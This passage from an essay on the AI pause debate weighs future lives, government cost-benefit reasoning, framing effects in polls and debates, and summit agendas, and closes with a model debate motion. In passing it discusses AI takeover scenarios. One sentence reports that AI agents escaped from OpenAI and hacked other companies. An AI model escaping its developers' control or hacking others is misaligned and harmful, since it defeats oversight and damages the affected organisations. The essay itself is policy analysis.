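Another remedy is to count each extra life for less as the population grows. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), a talk on how to do the most good, Bostrom says that ordinary people probably don't value living for a billion years a million times as much as living for a hundred, or raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one. But Parfit found that a limit on the value of happy lives leads to absurd results if suffering has no such limit. In a large enough population, a small proportion of miserable lives would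 then outweigh any number of excellent ones.

The worry about relying on tiny probabilities applies less to people who think AI is quite likely to kill everyone. Someone who believes that a year's delay would lower the risk by two percentage points doesn't need to count 10^23 future lives to justify the delay.

Vast stakes also make it hard to know which actions to support. Bostrom gives the example of funding nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It could bring new medicines, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also bring new weapons, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, though, irresponsible ones may build it first. And if serious safety work begins only when a big project does, starting early might give people longer to prepare. Bostrom sees no reason to think that further considerations would stop reversing the conclusion. Arguments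 about pausing AI are open to much the same reversals, and the further into the future they extend, the more reversals they are likely to miss.

### If AI carries on without us

Some people who favour faster AI argue that Bostrom's reasoning applies better to asteroids than to AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth with no intelligent life, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might build a civilisation and spread through the galaxy. On this view, extinction by AI would be a disaster for the 8.2 billion people killed, but AIs would inhabit the far future in place of humans. The deaths could then be weighed directly against the lives that faster medical progress would save.

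Bostrom's 2014 talk contains a reply, since he counts it as an existential catastrophe if Earth's descendants reach the stars but fail to use them for anything good. An AI civilisation might have no conscious members to enjoy it, or its members might be conscious and wretched. An AI with an arbitrary aim, of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear, has no particular reason to fill the galaxy with happy minds.

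The argument about consciousness is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's figure of 10^29 lives a second, which assumes that computers can run minds with valuable experiences. Someone who relies on that figure can't dismiss an AI civilisation just because it runs on computers. But Bostrom was counting minds with experiences like ours, and an AI that had replaced us might not create them.

The argument that an AI civilisation could make up for human extinction succeeds only if that civilisation would be worth, on average, almost exactly as much as a human one, or more. If it would be worth 90 percent as much, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still justify a delay of a million years under Bostrom's assumptions.

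A better objection is that a pause may not change who controls the far future. If it only postponed the same AI takeover from 2030 to 2040, the billion years after that would be no different. People who want a pause for the sake of the far future therefore have to show that it would lead to AI with better aims or keep people in control permanently.

### What governments could justify to the living

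Much of this dispute may be unnecessary. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the cost-benefit method that American agencies apply to road safety. Their chapter is in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

They start from published estimates of the chance of disaster over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. By their reckoning, this gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, some ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then consider a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years:

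1. The package lowers the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

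About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if future generations and foreigners are given no weight.

The 0.1-point figure is the weak part of the argument because it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is more likely. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about 0.002 points.

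They also think the longtermist argument is too demanding. A government that accepted it fully might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky fields, build sealed colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund them. Voters would reject this, and it would not lower the risk much further, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and later ones overlap with them. Suppose engineered germs have a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation if they do. Halving either chance lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Halving the other as well lowers it by only another 0.25 points.

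This is a strong case for spending money on safety, but it doesn't settle whether to slow AI down, because the package delays no cures. Shulman and Thornley themselves count lost cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation.

### Which decisions depend on the answer

The case for safety research, outside testing and pandemic preparation doesn't depend on whether people not yet born count, because these measures benefit living people enough to justify them. Whether a pause would backfire doesn't depend on it either. If a pause would make extinction more likely, counting future people strengthens the case against it.

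The length of a delay can depend heavily on who counts. The next table again assumes that AI would prevent every death. The last column shows how much a million-dollar grant would have to lower the chance of extinction to match a charity that saves 200 lives.

| Who counts | Delay worth a one-point cut | Delay worth a five-point cut | Cut needed from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 16 months | 6.6 years | 1 in 41 million |
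| Also 20–30 billion people to come | 4.5–6 years | 23–31 years | 1 in 140–190 million |
| Bostrom's billion-year future | 10 million years | 50 million years | 1 in 50 trillion |

(The delays in the last row use Bostrom's method, which compares years instead of lives. The grant figure uses his 10^16 future lives.)

A one-year pause that lowers the risk by two percentage points passes on every row. If it lowers the risk by only 0.3 points, it fails when only the living count but passes when 20 billion future people are included. The same is true of a fifteen-year halt that removes a 5 percent risk, so people who disagree about such a halt may disagree about whether the unborn count.

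The donor's choice is the most sensitive to whether people not yet born count. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading existential risk, so doubts about that risk make poverty and global health more attractive causes. A donor who shares those doubts, or who gives little weight to people who may never be born, has good reason to fund malaria bed nets.

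## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The wording of a question can settle a debate before anyone presents evidence. For example, a debate over a two-year pause in AI development could ask whether companies should gamble with eight billion lives, or whether regulators should leave cancer patients to die because of a danger nobody has seen. Almost anybody would say no to either question, but a no to the first supports the pause and a no to the second opposes it.

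Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which people judge the same choice differently when it is described differently. The best-known demonstration is in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with nobody saved otherwise, and 72 percent took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with all 600 dying otherwise. In this group 78 percent gambled, although the options were identical to the first group's.

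People tend to avoid risk when a choice is described by what they could keep, and to take risks when it is described by what they will lose. The wording "8.2 billion people are alive, and a launch could kill them" therefore favours caution, while "Everyone alive will die unless medicine changes" favours the launch. Bostrom uses a line similar to the second, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

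Tversky and Kahneman's experiment is an imperfect match for the AI question. Both of its options saved 200 people on average, but real policies hardly ever have equal average outcomes. People also tend to be cautious about small chances of large losses, which is why they buy insurance. A 1 percent risk of extinction might therefore alarm them however the alternative is described.

### Five choices of wording

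Whoever writes the question makes at least five choices that favour one side. The examples in this table are invented.

| Choice | Wording that favours caution | Wording that favours speed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Should we endanger a safe world? | Should we let 170,000 people die every day? | How many people would die under each policy by 2050, from all causes? |
| Comparison | Should we play Russian roulette with humanity? | Should a dying patient refuse surgery? | How likely is each outcome, and who would bear it? |
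| Burden of proof | Has anyone proved it safe? | Has anyone proved it dangerous? | How likely is each mistake, and how bad would it be? |
| Benefits | Is next year's chatbot worth the risk? | Should we give up AI's cures? | Which cures would come later, and by how long? |
| Meaning of "AI" | Should we build machines that could replace us? | Should doctors use AI? | Should companies train general models more capable than today's? |

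Bostrom is right that the present is not a "risk-free baseline", but the 170,000 daily deaths are also a misleading baseline, because many of them would happen under either policy.

Comparing AI development to Russian roulette implies that the odds are fixed, that the only prize is survival, and that the player can put the gun down. Bostrom objects that doing nothing is also eventually fatal, and compares launching superintelligence to bypass surgery. But his patient has severe heart disease and expects to live for several more months, while the average person has about 40 years left. The patient also agrees to the operation, and the surgeon has done it before. A closer comparison might be an untried operation on everybody at once, most of them healthy, by surgeons racing to be first. This comparison is also loaded, and it leaves out Amodei's point that careful builders can change the odds.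 It is better to state the odds without an analogy.

Which side bears the burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. A drug company must show that its product works before selling it, while a software company usually needs no permission. AI developers cannot currently prove that superintelligence is safe, and their critics cannot prove that it would cause extinction, so whichever side has to prove its case loses. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 American likely voters in June 2026, found that 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Fewer would probably have agreed if the question had asked whether patients should wait for new cures until companies could demonstrate control.

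People who favor developing AI quickly often count all its benefits as though slowing down would mean losing every one of them. Tristan Harris, who hosts the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, recalls a Senate forum on AI where the hope of a cancer cure seemed to overshadow every reason for going slower. People who favor caution can make the same mistake by treating a pause as if it removed the whole risk of extinction.

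The word "AI" causes unintended confusion. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the polling firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Among people who had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent of respondents who had also considered society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

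Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. This claim is too strong, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to think of its effects on society. But the result shows that a single percentage can combine opinions about quite different things, and these people may not have considered superintelligence.

### How bad extinction seems

Derek Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with catastrophes that killed 80 or 100 percent of humanity. They asked people to rank the two catastrophes and a world without one, and most ranked extinction worst. They then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent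 dying, or between 80 percent and 100 percent dying. They counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

| What participants read | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
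| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

(The American figure for people unable to have children could differ from the 19 percent by chance.)

The researchers think people concentrate on the victims unless something turns their attention to the future. A speaker who says only that AI could kill everyone is therefore describing a very large death toll, which an opponent can weigh against the large death toll from disease. Describing the centuries that would be lost strengthens the case for caution.

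Describing a world without disease or poverty to win support for faster AI could also give listeners more reason to fear extinction. Those who think only AI can create that world have a reason to reject a permanent halt, but still no reason to hurry.

People's priorities also depend on whether they have to compare issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, healthcare came first, poverty second and extinction sixth, just behind law and order.

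Comparing AI with other dangers can also put people off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at objections to a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people objected that war and pandemics mattered much more to ordinary people. Rethink Priorities points out that these objectors might still support measures against AI's risks.

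### One face and eight billion people

People are often moved more by a single victim than by a large number of victims. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants $5 and a chance to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14.

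People tend to respond more strongly to an identifiable person than to a large group, which favours whichever side can point to a patient. A father with pancreatic cancer, who has a name and a family, is easier to care about than "everyone". But the effect doesn't always help the case for developing AI faster, because nobody can tell in advance which patients a delay would kill. Campaigners have to choose someone who is ill now and suggest that faster AI would save that person, which may well be untrue.

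People also have trouble feeling the difference between large numbers. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The same effect could weaken the case for caution, if 8 billion deaths feel little worse than 62 million, or the case for speed, if 62 million deaths a year feel little worse than one million.

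Coleman and colleagues tried to correct this. They divided 1,000 Americans into two groups and asked one how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent. The other group first answered the same question about a danger to a city of one million, and then gave a median of 9.5 percent for extinction. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, the two groups gave almost the same answers.

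### Stories about doom and progress

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. If so, reading about extinction should make people worry less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five news items about extinction, present harms or benefits, or read nothing. They then rated what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

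The extinction stories raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. A larger experiment found no drop. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

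This is good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individual readers, at least after one short exposure. But the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still affect which research funders support and which dangers regulators study.

Stories about benefits can also change what people want from government. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made them more hopeful about those effects, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. A promise to cure cancer might well have a larger effect because it is more personal than a promise to save energy, but this is a guess. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, found that people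 who read about social progress supported AI more than those who read about a "Pandora's box", and that pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

Extinction may be a poor subject for a campaign even if the danger is real. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots.

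The researchers work for campaign groups and a communications agency, and they wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Their ranking doesn't measure how likely each danger is, and it dates from October 2025, before AI agents escaped from OpenAI and hacked other companies. A movement that wins support by talking about jobs may end up with rules about jobs, which would do little to prevent extinction.

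### What surveys find

Two surveys from 2025 asked different questions about AI and got different results. Ipsos found Americans split 42 to 41 percent over whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Pew Research Center asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel, and 50 percent were more concerned than excited, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Most of the rest felt both equally. Both results could be accurate, because a person can find a chatbot useful and still worry about where AI is going.

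Americans in more recent surveys tend to be worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, and 56 percent were concerned while 18 percent were excited. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) report that 48.6 percent of 2,519 adults consider AI very or extremely risky for society. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* found that concern rose in every age group between 2020 and 2026. Its respondents chose between AI's potential to improve life and risks such as job loss and data abuse, so their answers show little about extinction.

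The alternative a poll question offers can affect people's answers more than the policy itself does. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63 percent of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A newspaper could therefore use the same poll to report either that most voters want a ban or that few do.

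Another problem is putting benefits and risks at opposite ends of one scale. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the question "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?" with answers from 1, always an opportunity, to 7, always a risk. Amodei, who expects enormous benefits and enormous dangers, would presumably have to choose 4, as would someone who expects AI to change nothing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study in nine countries, avoids this problem by measuring benefits and risks separately.

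Answers differ widely between countries. When Ipsos asked its question in 32 countries in 2024, 83 percent of people in China and 80 percent in Indonesia saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. South Korea is rich, so income explains only part of the difference.

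People in poorer countries have good reasons to be more hopeful about AI. An AI adviser is more useful where doctors and teachers are scarce, and today's AI puts fewer jobs at risk there. In China, many people have seen incomes rise rapidly as new technology arrived. Some also see the fear of extinction as a rich country's concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that acting on this fear can reduce future suffering while ignoring "actual suffering" in the global South.

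Part of the gap comes from the surveys themselves. Ipsos surveys people online, so in poorer countries it mostly reaches people who are richer, better educated and more likely to live in cities than average. People in some cultures are also more likely to agree with any statement a pollster gives them.

Poor people are not necessarily more hopeful about AI than rich people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which those with lower incomes were substantially more worried about AI. Indonesia's 80 percent does not show that the world's poorest people want faster AI, since few of them took part in the survey that produced it.

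### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a sold-out concert hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark in favour and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Support then fell by three percentage points, leaving nearly two-thirds of the audience in favour. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* still records a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the organisers award the win to the side that gains votes.

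The two sides were answering different questions. Bengio and Tegmark took "threat" to mean a real possibility of disaster, so they only had to show that the chance was too large to ignore. LeCun argued that engineers would make AI safe as they developed it, as they had with jet aircraft. Mitchell called the disaster scenarios speculative and worried that they drew attention away from present harms. Someone could accept both Tegmark's claim that AI is dangerous if engineers fail to make it safe and LeCun's claim that they will succeed.

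The motion gave no probability or date and didn't mention AI's benefits. Someone who expected AI to cure cancer and put the chance of extinction at 5 percent could vote for the motion and still want companies to develop AI faster. The vote therefore can't show whether the audience wanted a pause.

A swing in the vote also can't show how many people changed their minds. A three-point swing could mean that only 3 percent did, as Munk Debates (2023) reports, or that 10 percent moved one way and 7 percent the other.

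*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Nate Soares and his host, Greg Kestin, reports on an event at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 61 percent of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed theirs the most.

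Kestin raised counterarguments, but Soares had no opposing speaker, whereas LeCun and Mitchell had argued against Bengio and Tegmark. That may explain some of the difference between the two events, though the audiences also differed and answered different questions. The 89 had chosen to hear Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also changed their question. *Big bang, low bar* notes that discussions of existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by 2023. That November, Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

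The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its headings were people, planet and progress, and safe and trusted AI was one of its seven working themes.

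Nobody had shown that AI had become less dangerous between the Bletchley and India meetings, but the hosts, their priorities and the American government had changed. India had good reason to ask what AI could do for farmers and clinics, a question delegates at Bletchley had largely left aside. But a meeting about safety favours people who can describe disasters, and one about impact favours people with a product to show. Neither title prompts ministers to decide how much of a benefit they would postpone to reduce a given danger.

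### A motion about one decision

Both sides would have to argue about the same decision if the motion were:

*From July 2027, the United States and China should suspend for two years the training of general AI models more capable than any now in use, instead of keeping their current rules, because on balance this would leave people now alive better off.*

| Phrase | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| From July 2027 … for two years | A fixed start and end make this a pause, so neither side can argue about a permanent ban. They also limit the cost to about 124 million deaths, even if AI would prevent every death. |
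| The United States and China | If both stop, neither can overtake the other. Opponents can still argue that one would cheat, but they have to say how likely that is. |
| Suspend the training of general AI models more capable than any now in use | Hospitals keep the AI they have, and researchers can still build narrow systems. Opponents can count only the benefits that need better general models. |
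| Instead of keeping their current rules | Voters know what they are choosing between. Without this phrase, some would compare the pause with no regulation and others with strict safety standards. |
| On balance | Neither side has to prove its case beyond doubt. Each has to estimate how much the pause would change the risk and how many deaths it would cause. |
| People now alive | Both sides count the same people. A second vote could include future generations. |
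| Better off | Poverty and loss of freedom count as well as deaths. |

Supporters of a halt or of pacing may dislike this motion because it proposes neither. They could change the policy and keep the rest.

Even this wording puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since people who are unsure tend to vote for no change. The organisers could use Tversky and Kahneman's method and give a randomly chosen half of the audience the opposite motion, that the two countries should keep their current rules instead of pausing. If support for the pause differed between the halves by more than chance would explain, the wording would still be affecting the result.
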